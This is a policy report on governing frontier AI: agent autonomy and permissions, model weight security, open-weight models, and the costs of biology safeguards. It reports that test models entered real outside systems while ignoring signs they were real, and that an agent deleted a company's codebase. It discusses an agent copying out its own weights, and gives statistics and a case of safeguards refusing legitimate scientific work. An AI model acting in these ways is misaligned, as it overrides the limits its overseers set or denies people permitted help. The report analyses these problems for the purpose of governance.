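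A limit on the *finished model* would be easier to write, for instance as a maximum time horizon, but what a model can do depends partly on what people add to it. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), most of whose authors work at Google DeepMind, calls these additions "non-model gains" and describes three kinds. A user can run the model with more computing power while it is answering, build software around it that supplies tools and coordinates several copies, or give the model something its developer never had, such as classified data.

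A model with only 4 billion parameters matched larger reasoning models once researchers let it generate and combine many attempts. Big Sleep, a Google system that gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first AI agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown software flaw.

A hypothetical example shows how such additions could defeat a limit on time horizons. A model that succeeds at two-hour tasks half the time would complete a 16-hour job made up of eight two-hour parts about 0.4 percent of the time, given one attempt at each part. If a program checked each part and allowed up to five independent attempts, each part would succeed about 97 percent of the time and the whole job about 78 percent, with no change to the model. Many jobs have no automatic check, and METR chooses tasks that can't be trivially split into independent pieces. But a regulator who tested only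 the bare model would miss this improvement on jobs that can be both split and automatically checked.

Goemans and colleagues still want rules for models, and would add rules for the systems people build on them, the companies that provide them, the agents themselves and the cloud services that run them. Their examples are persuasive, even though Google has an obvious interest in regulators looking beyond its models. Goemans and colleagues also accept that progress in the underlying models may remain the main constraint.

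The *software around the model* turns a question-answering system into an agent, so it seems a natural target for regulation, but it is easy to write and copy. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenClaw, an agent program whose code anyone can download, and its offshoots became the fastest-growing open-source projects in history in early 2026. A government could regulate the companies that sell agent software, but it could do little about a free program on someone's own computer.

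*Permissions* determine what an agent can access and do, including which files it may change, whether it can spend money, and whether a person must approve an action. They apply regardless of which model the agent uses or how sophisticated the surrounding software is. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a framework from Singapore's government technology agency, recommends classifying agents by the actions they can take, such as running code or making payments, rather than by the tools they use. Many tools do the same thing, and a single tool can allow many actions, so rules for each tool would soon be out of date.

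Restricting an agent's permissions also addresses harms that need no long-term planning. In July 2025, an AI agent deleted a software company's entire codebase, according to the Singapore document. A maximum time horizon would probably not have prevented this, but denying the agent the power to delete would have.

*Running time* is the most literal thing to limit in a long-horizon agent. Keep the Future Human proposes chips that permit a fixed amount of computation and then stop until a licensing body renews permission. Withholding renewal would switch the model off, which would be valuable in an emergency. But this is a poor way to limit the size of the tasks an agent can take on, because an agent that works five times as fast as a person can finish 40 hours of human work in one 8-hour session. It could also save its notes when the session ends and resume the same goal in the next. Preventing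 that would require controlling the agent's memory too, and an agent that lost its memory after every session would be much less useful to legitimate users.

### What customers want from agents

For companies, the strongest objection is that long-horizon agency is a feature they sell. Businesses want agents that can fix a fault in a large program or prepare a report without someone checking every step. Bengio and colleagues describe a sharp rise in releases of increasingly autonomous agents in 2025, which continued into 2026. A rogue system would need the same planning and persistence as these agents, so separability is low, as it is for replication.

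Long-horizon agency is easier to separate from useful capabilities in some products than in others. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is extremely capable in one field and has no autonomy. A company that uses AI to summarise documents or answer routine questions may not need an agent that can work for a week. Aguirre's liability rule therefore leaves such products alone. The burden falls on general agents for long, varied work, the area where developers are competing hardest.

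Customers also have reasons to want limits on agents. The Singapore document lists doubts about reliability and security among the main obstacles to adopting them. A bank may prefer an agent that asks before it moves money, so requiring approval at that point would cost the developer few sales. But requiring approval for every small step would defeat the purpose of buying an agent.

### Restricting control and knowledge instead

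In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, thinks policymakers focus too much on limiting intelligence. Luuk describes three ways an agent can affect the world. It can use intelligence to discover something new and then act on it, follow existing know-how, or simply use the control it has been given. All three require control, meaning the set of actions the agent can actually carry out, but only discovery requires much intelligence. Limiting intelligence therefore leaves the other two routes open.

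He also argues that intelligence speeds up discovery less than people assume. In his model, an agent repeatedly picks an idea to test. With probability β it picks the best one available, and otherwise it picks at random from a pool in which a fraction r are productive. Its chance of picking a productive idea is

π = β + (1 − β)r

If one idea in ten is productive, an agent with β = 0.9 succeeds 91 percent of the time and one with β = 0.1 succeeds 19 percent of the time, so the first agent is about 4.8 times as fast. The advantage grows as good ideas become rarer, but it can never exceed the ratio of the two β values, which is nine in this case.

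Each test also takes time, no matter how intelligent the agent is. In Luuk's simulations, an agent that always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, as in a physical laboratory, and 9.4 when they were fast, as in software. Adding mandatory approvals in the software case cut a highly intelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

That last result supports approvals less than it seems to. If an able agent needs 10 days for a project and an ordinary one needs 86, adding 30 days of approvals to each cuts the able agent's speed advantage from 8.6 times to 2.9, but the able agent still finishes in 40 days. The simulation treats an approval only as a delay, while the main value of a real approval is that somebody might refuse. Luuk says the simulations illustrate his argument and do not model deployed systems.

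He presents people who would limit intelligence with a dilemma. If an AI system improved itself very quickly, nobody could reduce its intelligence in time, and if it improved slowly, limits on control and knowledge would have time to work. This is a good argument against relying on reducing the intelligence of a system that is already running. It doesn't apply to the proposal by Cohen and colleagues, which would stop the system from being built.

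Luuk is also closer to the advocates of limited agency than his title suggests. He wants developers to limit agency through permissions, keeping models in an advisory role by default and requiring explicit approval before they act alone. For the most important actions, he recommends approval by several people or a physical key, so that no software can complete the action by itself.

Luuk concedes two serious weaknesses. First, the argument about slow experiments fails in purely digital settings, where most agents now work, because an agent there can try thousands of things quickly. Second, limits on control are ultimately futile if every complex system has a flaw that leads to critical powers and a sufficiently intelligent agent will find it. He replies that the agent would also have to reach the flaw and use it before defenders reacted, and whether it could do so depends on how people have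 built the particular system. He also expects commercial pressure to work against his advice, because customers want agents that can do more things with fewer delays.

### Tests that reached real systems

Events in 2026 gave some evidence of how well limits on control hold up. In a September assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given the models internet access. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but judged that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

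CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar incidents, in which their models entered real companies' systems during tests. METR investigated how agents behaved in the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to slow its training.

These cases support Luuk on one point. In the four cases Anthropic described, the models were doing their assigned work, and no hidden long-term plan is needed to explain what happened. A working barrier between the test and the internet would have prevented the harm regardless of the models' beliefs or goals.

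Instructions were a poor substitute for that barrier. The UK AI Security Institute replayed an incident from one of its tests and found that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. The institute had run the original test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, so the result is weak evidence of how often a commercial product would do this. It is still a reason to enforce a boundary in the software and network rather than only describe it to the agent.

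The incidents also show how easily people get permissions wrong. The organisations were running security tests and knew the models might be dangerous, yet a mistake in the set-up removed the boundary. A second barrier would help if the same mistake could not remove both.

A test agent can do its job without the internet, but a commercial agent that books travel or maintains a company's servers needs access to real systems. Instead of disconnecting it, its owner can give it a separate account with few permissions, cap its spending and require a person to approve any irreversible action.

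## Protecting model weights from theft and release

The owner of an AI agent can limit what it does only while they control the machines it runs on. Anyone else who obtains the model's weights can run it on their own machines, without a spending cap or monitoring, and train it to stop refusing requests. *Weight exfiltration*, the unauthorised removal of weights from the developer's systems, would therefore undo most of the safeguards that companies attach to their capability thresholds.

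*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains why a thief would want the weights in particular. Training a leading model takes data, expertise and a great deal of computing power. The report cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old. Running a trained model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). At that price, a thief could generate about 150 million words for $1,000.

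Fissile material has the same attraction, but stolen plutonium leaves a gap in the owner's stock that inspectors can find, whereas a thief who copies weights leaves the original in place. The thief can also make more copies, so police who recover one can't tell whether they have found them all.

A developer can also publish weights deliberately, which makes the model *open-weight*. Publication gives the model to criminals, but also to researchers and security teams. A thief who wants an advantage over rivals has a reason to keep the copy secret, so the authorities might still contain it, although that secrecy can fail. Meta's language model leaked online in 2023, and the French company Mistral confirmed a leak in January 2024.

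An AI agent might also copy out its own weights, as a dishonest employee could. In Palisade's replication experiment, the Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves because they had no access to their weights. RAND recommends a similar barrier for authorised staff, who should work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. The same software would restrict an AI agent, as long as the agent could not alter it.

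### Five classes of attacker

RAND interviewed about 30 experts and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Individual professional hackers; capable groups with other priorities |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
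| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | Many of the leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of operations that such a state cares about most |

The measures become much more demanding at the higher security levels. At SL2, a company keeps all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems. At SL3, it also reduces the number of people with access. At SL4, it must build critical protections into hardware, because RAND does not trust software alone to stop states. At SL5, it keeps any weights not in use for customers on a network with no outside connection.

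A company has to defend every route to the weights. RAND sorts the routes into nine categories, which include bribery and physical break-ins as well as hacking. If each category gave an attacker an independent 5 percent chance of stealing the weights, the attacker's overall chance would be about 37 percent. Closing one category would lower it only to 34 percent, while halving the chance in all nine would lower it to 20 percent.

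RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, is a first attempt to write detailed requirements for data centres at that level, which companies would still have to build.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. There is little public evidence to settle this, since most advanced attackers go undetected for years.

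### What companies promise and what laws require

Protecting model weights is one of the most common promises in companies' safety policies. METR found it in 11 of the 12 policies it reviewed, while fewer included capability thresholds.

Most of the specific promises were at roughly SL3. Anthropic promised that models above a certain threshold would be highly protected against most attackers, including criminal groups, corporate spies and its own employees. The promise covered state programmes only if they used broad, untargeted techniques. Microsoft promised to protect its high-risk models against most cybercrime groups and insiders, and xAI said it could already stop a motivated attacker who had no state backing. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models as far as was technically feasible and "commercially practicable".

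Google's policy used RAND's levels directly. It recommended SL2 for models that reach its first thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks, and SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI research. For a model that could replace a research team, it recommended SL4 but added that the whole field would have to adopt that level. This condition makes some sense, because a state that fails to steal one company's model can try to steal an equally good one from a competitor. But it also means that the firmest promises don't cover theft by the most capable attackers.

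Outsiders can't easily check whether companies keep these promises. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker relied on a personal estimate because the information isn't public. Companies have a fair reason to keep the details of their defences secret, since publishing them would help attackers, but an auditor could inspect them in private and publish only the security level reached. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, audit findings went to the company's own management.

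The law also lets developers largely decide how much security is enough. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice commit to enough cybersecurity to keep the risks from theft and unauthorised release acceptable. They must also state which attackers they aim to stop, including insiders and outside attackers without state backing. The SB 53 clause doesn't require developers to specify attackers, and it doesn't restrict those that choose to publish their weights.

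The Trump administration has not released its framework for reviewing AI models, so the public doesn't know which ones it covers (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*). The framework reportedly does not cover open-weight models so far (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that the government should treat the security of leading AI companies as a national security responsibility. If SL5 requires help from national security agencies, a company can't reach it through its own spending alone.

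### Why locking up weights costs users little

Most customers send requests to a company's server and never handle the weights, so the company can restrict access to the weights without removing anything those customers use. Separability is therefore much better than for replication or long-horizon agency, where the dangerous skills are also the ones customers pay for.

Protecting the weights mainly burdens the developer's own staff, who lose convenience and speed. Some of RAND's experts wanted no more than a few dozen people to have access to the weights, while others called that limit unnecessary or unjustified. Better software would ease the conflict between security and convenience by letting researchers run experiments without being able to read the whole weight file.

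Theft of model weights is harder to detect than missing plutonium, but the large size of the files makes detection easier. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte. If hardware limited the data leaving a secure system to one megabyte per second, copying a terabyte would take more than 11 days, which would give guards time to notice. RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits. Supporters thought legitimate users would barely notice them, while critics expected them to severely harm legitimate use and provide little protection.

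A thief needs a model's weights to run it outside the developer's control, but someone who only wants a model with similar abilities can get one in other ways.

### Other ways to get a similar model

People who can't obtain a model's weights could train a model themselves. This is expensive, but knowledge of better training methods lowers the cost, and that knowledge is harder to guard than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that it is spread across source code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that people can pass some of it on in a brief conversation.

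A developer can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights through *distillation*, which means collecting a large number of the model's answers and training a weaker model to produce similar ones. Records of the stronger model's step-by-step reasoning are especially useful for this, and xAI's policy warns that they let others reproduce advanced abilities with far less computing power.

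In October 2026 Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to distill its Claude models. According to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, the response included stopping users from editing conversation history, because edits could help them extract the models' reasoning. By then the US government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on its export blacklist over distillation.

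Distillation is much harder to distinguish from ordinary use than theft is. A company that sends millions of requests may be copying the model or may just have many customers of its own. Limits on the number of requests, or on how much of a model's reasoning users can see, therefore affect legitimate developers too.

The easiest substitute is an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The main recent estimates of how far these models trail the best closed ones come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI is the US government's AI testing centre, and GLM-5.2 is a Chinese model released in June 2026.

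| Source | Ability | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks, so by its measure the gap has narrowed. AISI cautions that this doesn't predict whether open models will soon match the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

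Public tests may make open models look closer to closed models than they are, because developers can train on the questions or similar ones. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 tests and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 well behind Claude Opus 4.6 on a private software test, although their cyber abilities were similar.

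These lags limit how long weight security can keep an ability from spreading. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and an open-weight model matches it in July. A thief who copies the closed model in February has its abilities five months before the public does, while one who copies it in June has them only one month before. Security therefore matters most for the newest models, including unreleased ones.

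A gap of a few months can still be valuable. AISI describes it as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the same abilities without safeguards. This helps more with software, which a company can update in days, than with biological threats, where a vaccine or a new ventilation system takes much longer.

### After someone has trained a dangerous model

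Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *The Closing Window* that a government probably couldn't reverse the creation of a model that turned out to be too dangerous.

Barnett calls verifiable deletion of model weights an unsolved problem. Training a large model creates many copies of its weights, because each group of chips holds its own copy and developers save more during training. A developer could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to a rival government. Even tamper-proof training records wouldn't be enough, because someone might have copied the weights from the hardware without leaving a trace. The developer might also want to keep a copy.

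If nobody can confirm that a model is gone, governments must monitor every group of computers that could run it to make sure none does. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. A country with a million chips could have at most 100 clusters of 10,000, but it could have 125,000 clusters of eight. Barnett concludes that preventing the training would be far cheaper, and his plan relies on caps on training compute.

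If a developer shared a dangerous model with a small group, the authorities might stop it from spreading further, though they could hardly verify that they had succeeded. They would have little chance if the developer published the model and thousands of people downloaded it. Barnett rates such a release as almost impossible to reverse.

The point about deletion is persuasive, and it supports an AI version of the firebreak argument from mirror life, that developers should stop early because nobody can undo the last step. The argument is harder to apply, because Barnett's category of "catastrophically dangerous" models includes any that someone could modify to help build a more dangerous successor. He also concedes that nobody knows how to recognise the point of no return in advance, so he recommends acting early. A cautious regulator who followed this advice could block many models that would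 have done no harm.

Controlling only some of the computers that run models could also help. A few chips can run a dangerous model, but not 100,000 copies of it at once. An attack that needs many copies, or a great deal of computation for each answer, still requires a large data centre, which a government could monitor. Such monitoring would not help against a danger that a single copy could create, such as expert advice on a biological weapon.

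Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, graded how ready the necessary tools are:

| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Limits on publishing weights | High |
| Monitoring at the level of a data centre | High |
| Security for weights | Medium |
| Controls built into chips | Low |
| Monitoring or restricting consumer computers | Low |
| Models that run only on particular hardware | Low |
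| Models that nobody can retrain for dangerous tasks | Low |

"Low" means that a measure has no working prototype. Governments could use the nearly ready measures either before dangerous weights spread or, afterwards, at large data centres. They have very little that would work against a model on small private computers. In August 2025, Epoch AI reported that models able to run on consumer hardware matched the best AI within a year.

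Barnett therefore wants governments to track AI chips now, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips. A university laboratory could still run most of its experiments on rented computing power, but it would need a provider's permission. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also looks for chokepoints other than the weights themselves, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

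### The case for open weights

Some safety research requires direct access to a model's weights. AISI warns about the risks of open weights, but one of its teams depends on them for this kind of research. Users can also run an open model on their own computers without sending private data to its developer, and adapt it to a particular task. They can keep using the same version for years, whereas a company can alter or withdraw a model that it hosts.

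Open models compete on price too. AISI estimated that one of its long simulated cyberattacks cost about $85 to run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 for the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open but less capable. The Business Software Alliance told US lawmakers that companies in many industries benefit from lower AI costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Anthropic, which keeps its own weights closed, and the chipmaker Nvidia both oppose blanket bans on open-weight models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

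Supporters of open weights also say the weights help potential victims of attacks. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the security incident involving OpenAI's models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI, a research group, replied that attackers adapt faster than defenders, because a hospital can't change its methods in a week as a ransomware gang can. The Hugging Face case is good evidence that a technically expert company can benefit from open weights, but it is little evidence about whether hospitals can.

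The most far-reaching objection is that if only a few companies may hold capable models and the government decides who can use them, both gain a great deal of control over everyone else. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects the US government to restrict open models first, because users can train the safeguards out of them. He fears that the government could then use its control of chips and the best AI to stop anyone else from catching up, making the restrictions permanent.

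Leicht accepts that the security risks are real and thinks some restriction is inevitable. He wants civilian agencies, Congress and independent evaluators to share the authority, so that it doesn't all go to intelligence agencies. He also urges supporters of open weights to fund research into removing dangerous abilities from models in ways that are hard to reverse. Developers could then publish the rest of the model, but this kind of removal is close to one of the measures that Barnett and colleagues rated low for readiness.

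Barnett and colleagues list concentration of power among the dangers of AI and admit that their own proposals would greatly expand governments' authority. They reply that controlling dangerous models after they spread would be far more intrusive. This is plausible, since monitoring a hundred data centres invades fewer people's privacy than monitoring everyone with a few powerful chips. But they assume that governments would otherwise try to control those models, and that governments would give up the early powers if the danger never appeared.

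A narrower rule would require developers to test only their most capable models for dangerous abilities before publishing the weights. Testing would come first because a developer can't take weights back once they are published. Such a rule would be a form of licensing, and it is unclear whether American courts would treat weights as speech. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include the constitutional protections for speech whether or not they do.

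## The cost to beneficial uses

Requiring tests before anyone publishes a highly capable model's weights would burden a handful of developers, while capping the length of task an AI agent may take on would burden every business that uses agents. If both rules lowered a risk by the same amount, a regulator would have good reason to prefer the testing rule.

Restrictions on early steps tend to hinder more legitimate work than restrictions on later ones, because people need the early steps for many different goals. For example, almost everyone who uses an AI model wants it to reason well and follow a plan. Some of them want help with biology, and a few of those study dangerous viruses.

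Suppose a million people use a general AI skill and 100 of them work on something close to a weapon. A check on the general skill that wrongly stops 1 percent of legitimate users will stop about 10,000 people. A check on only the work close to a weapon will stop about 10, even if it wrongly stops 10 percent of legitimate users.

Restricting a later step leaves less time to act. A state that already has plutonium metal may need only days to shape it into weapon components, and the RAND reply on mirror life argued for a wide firebreak because nobody could recall a released organism. Still, a step's position is only a rough guide to the burden of restricting it, and the number of legitimate users who need the step is a better one. Securing model weights, for example, takes effect before any misuse but barely affects customers, because they never handle the weights.

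### Five instruments

Regulators can act on the same step in lighter or heavier ways.

| Instrument | Who carries most of the burden | What a legitimate user may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Developers | Almost nothing |
| Checks on users | Everyone who wants the product | Time and privacy, or access for people without the right papers |
| Tiered access | Specialists who need the less restricted version | Time to apply, or the better version if they fail |
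| Licences | Developers, and their customers through delay and price | Products that arrive late or never |
| Bans | Everyone who would have used the thing | The use itself |

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues for staying near the top of this table for now. It proposes that governments avoid strict rules and spend heavily on information, expert staff and flexible legal powers, so that they can regulate competently if the need becomes clear. Taxpayers would bear the cost, and the burden on AI companies would be negligible.

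Their main reason is that governments predict technology badly and then find their rules hard to undo. In 1992 the US Congress regulated home taping, and the personal computer soon made most of that law obsolete. They also argue that barriers to nuclear power have probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution. That estimate depends on how much coal cheap nuclear power would have replaced, but it illustrates how a restriction can harm people who may never know it.

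Reporting doesn't stop anyone, so this strategy needs enough time to act between the warning and the harm. OpenAI had only a few days of new test results before it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Winter and Bullock accept that binding rules may become necessary if serious dangers appear, and they want governments to build capacity early because building it takes years.

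The burden also depends on what a rule regulates. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules about uses put the compliance work on businesses that adopt AI, which can deter these customers and indirectly slow development. Rules about models spare those businesses but need a threshold for which models to cover. The usual threshold, training compute, can miss capable models. OpenAI's small o1-mini beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, yet it would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold in SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

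Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer rules that apply to large developers as companies, such as those that spend more than a set amount on AI research each year. Small firms and ordinary customers would have no paperwork. These rules would miss a small developer that cheaply copies a dangerous ability from a larger one.

### A worked example

Hypothetical Rule A requires an identity check for everyone who uses a certain kind of AI model, and hypothetical Rule B requires a few thousand laboratories to hold a licence. The figures are invented, and all amounts are per year.

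| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| People or laboratories affected | 1,000,000 | 5,000 |
| Cost to each | $50 | $2,000 |
| Total cost | $50 million | $10 million |
| Cut in the chance of the harm | 0.05 percentage points | 0.02 percentage points |
| Benefit if the harm is $100 billion | $50 million | $20 million |
| Net gain if the harm is $100 billion | Zero | $10 million |
| Net gain if the harm is $1 trillion | $450 million | $190 million |

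The benefit of a rule is the cut in probability times the size of the harm. For Rule A, 0.0005 × $100 billion is $50 million, which only just covers the cost. Rule B reduces the probability less but costs much less, so its net benefit is higher. If the harm is ten times as large, the benefits grow tenfold while the costs stay the same, and Rule A has the higher net benefit. The net benefits are equal when the harm is about $133 billion.

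A regulator won't know the size of the harm in advance. Suppose it has a 90 percent chance of being $100 billion and a 10 percent chance of being $1 trillion. The average is $190 billion, which gives Rule A a net gain of $45 million and Rule B $28 million. Rule A is now better on average, even though Rule B is better in the most likely case. How much each rule cuts the probability of harm is even more uncertain, because those figures come from the kind of expert opinion used to fill gaps in biological risk estimates.

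Totals also don't show how costs are distributed. Most people would barely notice $50, but $2,000 and a month of paperwork might end a small laboratory's project, which would also hurt the patients it would have helped. If delayed research costs the public another $3,000 per laboratory, Rule B's total cost rises to $25 million, and the rule makes a net loss of $5 million at the smaller harm.

Finally, in this arithmetic, a $1 trillion harm counts as ten times as bad as a $100 billion one. That may be reasonable for damage a country can repair, but it is a poor way to value human extinction, because nobody would be left to recover or learn from the mistake.

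### What biology safeguards refuse

In theory, restricting the dangerous capability itself should leave most legitimate work alone. How well this works depends on whether the people or software enforcing the restriction can recognise the danger. Several teams measured this in 2026 for the safeguards that stop AI models from helping with biological weapons. Developers train the model to decline dangerous requests and, as a second layer, run separate filters, called classifiers, that can block a request before the model answers.

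Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Within each set the task stayed the same and only the target protein changed. The benign version used an ordinary human protein. The dual-use version used a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism, though still in the context of legitimate research. They tested 19 models, including these six:

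| Model | Benign requests refused | Dual-use requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% |

Opus 4.7 refused benign requests more than twice as often as Opus 4.6. It could not refuse more of the dual-use requests, because Opus 4.6 already refused all of them. Grok 4.20 best distinguished benign requests from dual-use ones. But a high refusal rate on dual-use requests can also block legitimate work, since a vaccine researcher might have good reason to send one.

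In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) found far fewer wrongful refusals. Most of the 52 models they tested answered more than 98 percent of benign questions, and even the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 76 percent. Opus 4.7 answered 79 percent, though it had refused most of the benign protein-design requests. The results probably differ because the *BioTIER* questions include general biology and widely known facts, while Weidener and colleagues asked for working protocols. Refusals therefore affect practising scientists more than students.

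Wrongful refusals do more damage when an AI agent carries out a whole project. If a project has ten steps and a safeguard wrongly blocks 5 percent of steps at random, about 40 percent of projects will fail. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 61 legitimate tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks that concealed a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusals ranged from 7 to 74 percent on the legitimate tasks and from 1 to 62 percent on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused the legitimate tasks more often than the hazardous ones.

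Wintermute and colleagues think the filters were mostly reacting to words. One of their legitimate tasks, which resembles antivenom development, mentions a snake toxin. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI's filter blocked 40 percent of the legitimate tasks, while the model declined only another 4 percent. When models could examine the biology, they sometimes spotted hazards they otherwise missed, but the evidence for this is limited because the filters blocked so many requests.

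More precise safeguards seem possible. Marshall and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro twice in 2026 and found that it refused 45.5 percent of risky questions the first time and 73.5 percent the second, with almost no change in its answers to benign ones. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a screen for plans to write or edit genomes that refused none of 288 legitimate plans. With a sample of that size, the true refusal rate could still be about 1 percent. The plans also followed fixed templates, so the screen might refuse more of the plans that real scientists write in their own words.

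The benefit of a strict safeguard also depends on what other models are available. DeepSeek-V3.1, whose weights anyone can download, answered 379 of the 398 risky questions in *BioTIER*. *BioTIER* recorded only whether a model gave the requested information, and a weaker model's answers may be wrong or useless. Refusals by the strictest models therefore protect the public mainly where those models could give correct, useful information that the permissive ones can't.

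### A deliberate over-block

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company explains that it expected to block many questions wrongly and accepted this because its tests suggested the model could significantly help someone make a weapon. The alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months while building a better classifier.

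Blocked questions went to Claude Opus 5, an older and weaker model, so most users still got an answer. But *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes harmless requests that triggered the block and sessions that stopped mid-task. A business customer told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

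In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and cut these handovers by about 85 percent in its own tests. The change mostly helped students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Fable 5 still handed over requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, published that month, offered up to $50,000 in credits per research project, but biologists and chemists could use theirs only on weaker models.

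Customers' complaints gave Anthropic a reason to make its safeguards more precise. Such complaints could equally push a company to make its safeguards too weak, because most of the people a biological attack would harm are not its customers.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

A developer can also remove hazardous documents from the training data, so that the model never learns what they contain. The best-known test is *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, which trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered data. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the training computation, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

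The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. This makes filtering attractive for open-weight models, whose users can easily remove refusals. It also partly answers Barnett and colleagues, who rated models that nobody can retrain for dangerous tasks as far from ready. But a filtered model can still use hazardous information supplied in a prompt or found with a search tool.

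Filtering is also less likely to harm "unrelated" abilities than related ones, and vaccine developers need knowledge close to the material a filter removes. To restore that knowledge for a verified scientist, an AI developer would have to train a second model, whereas it can lift a refusal by changing a setting. Marshall and colleagues would therefore remove only the narrowest and most dangerous category, such as detailed help with obtaining live high-risk pathogens, and keep other sensitive material for approved users.

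### Tiered access

Under *tiered access*, the public gets a restricted version of a model, and people who pass a check get a fuller one. The best argument for it is that a vaccine researcher and a weapon-maker may ask the same question. No classifier can tell them apart from the question alone, but an institution can confirm who the researcher is. DNA sellers already rely on such checks for sensitive orders.

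According to *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1 is for vetted security specialists and life scientists, who apply through separate programmes. Fable 5.1 can look for software flaws, but requests for code that exploits them go to a weaker model.

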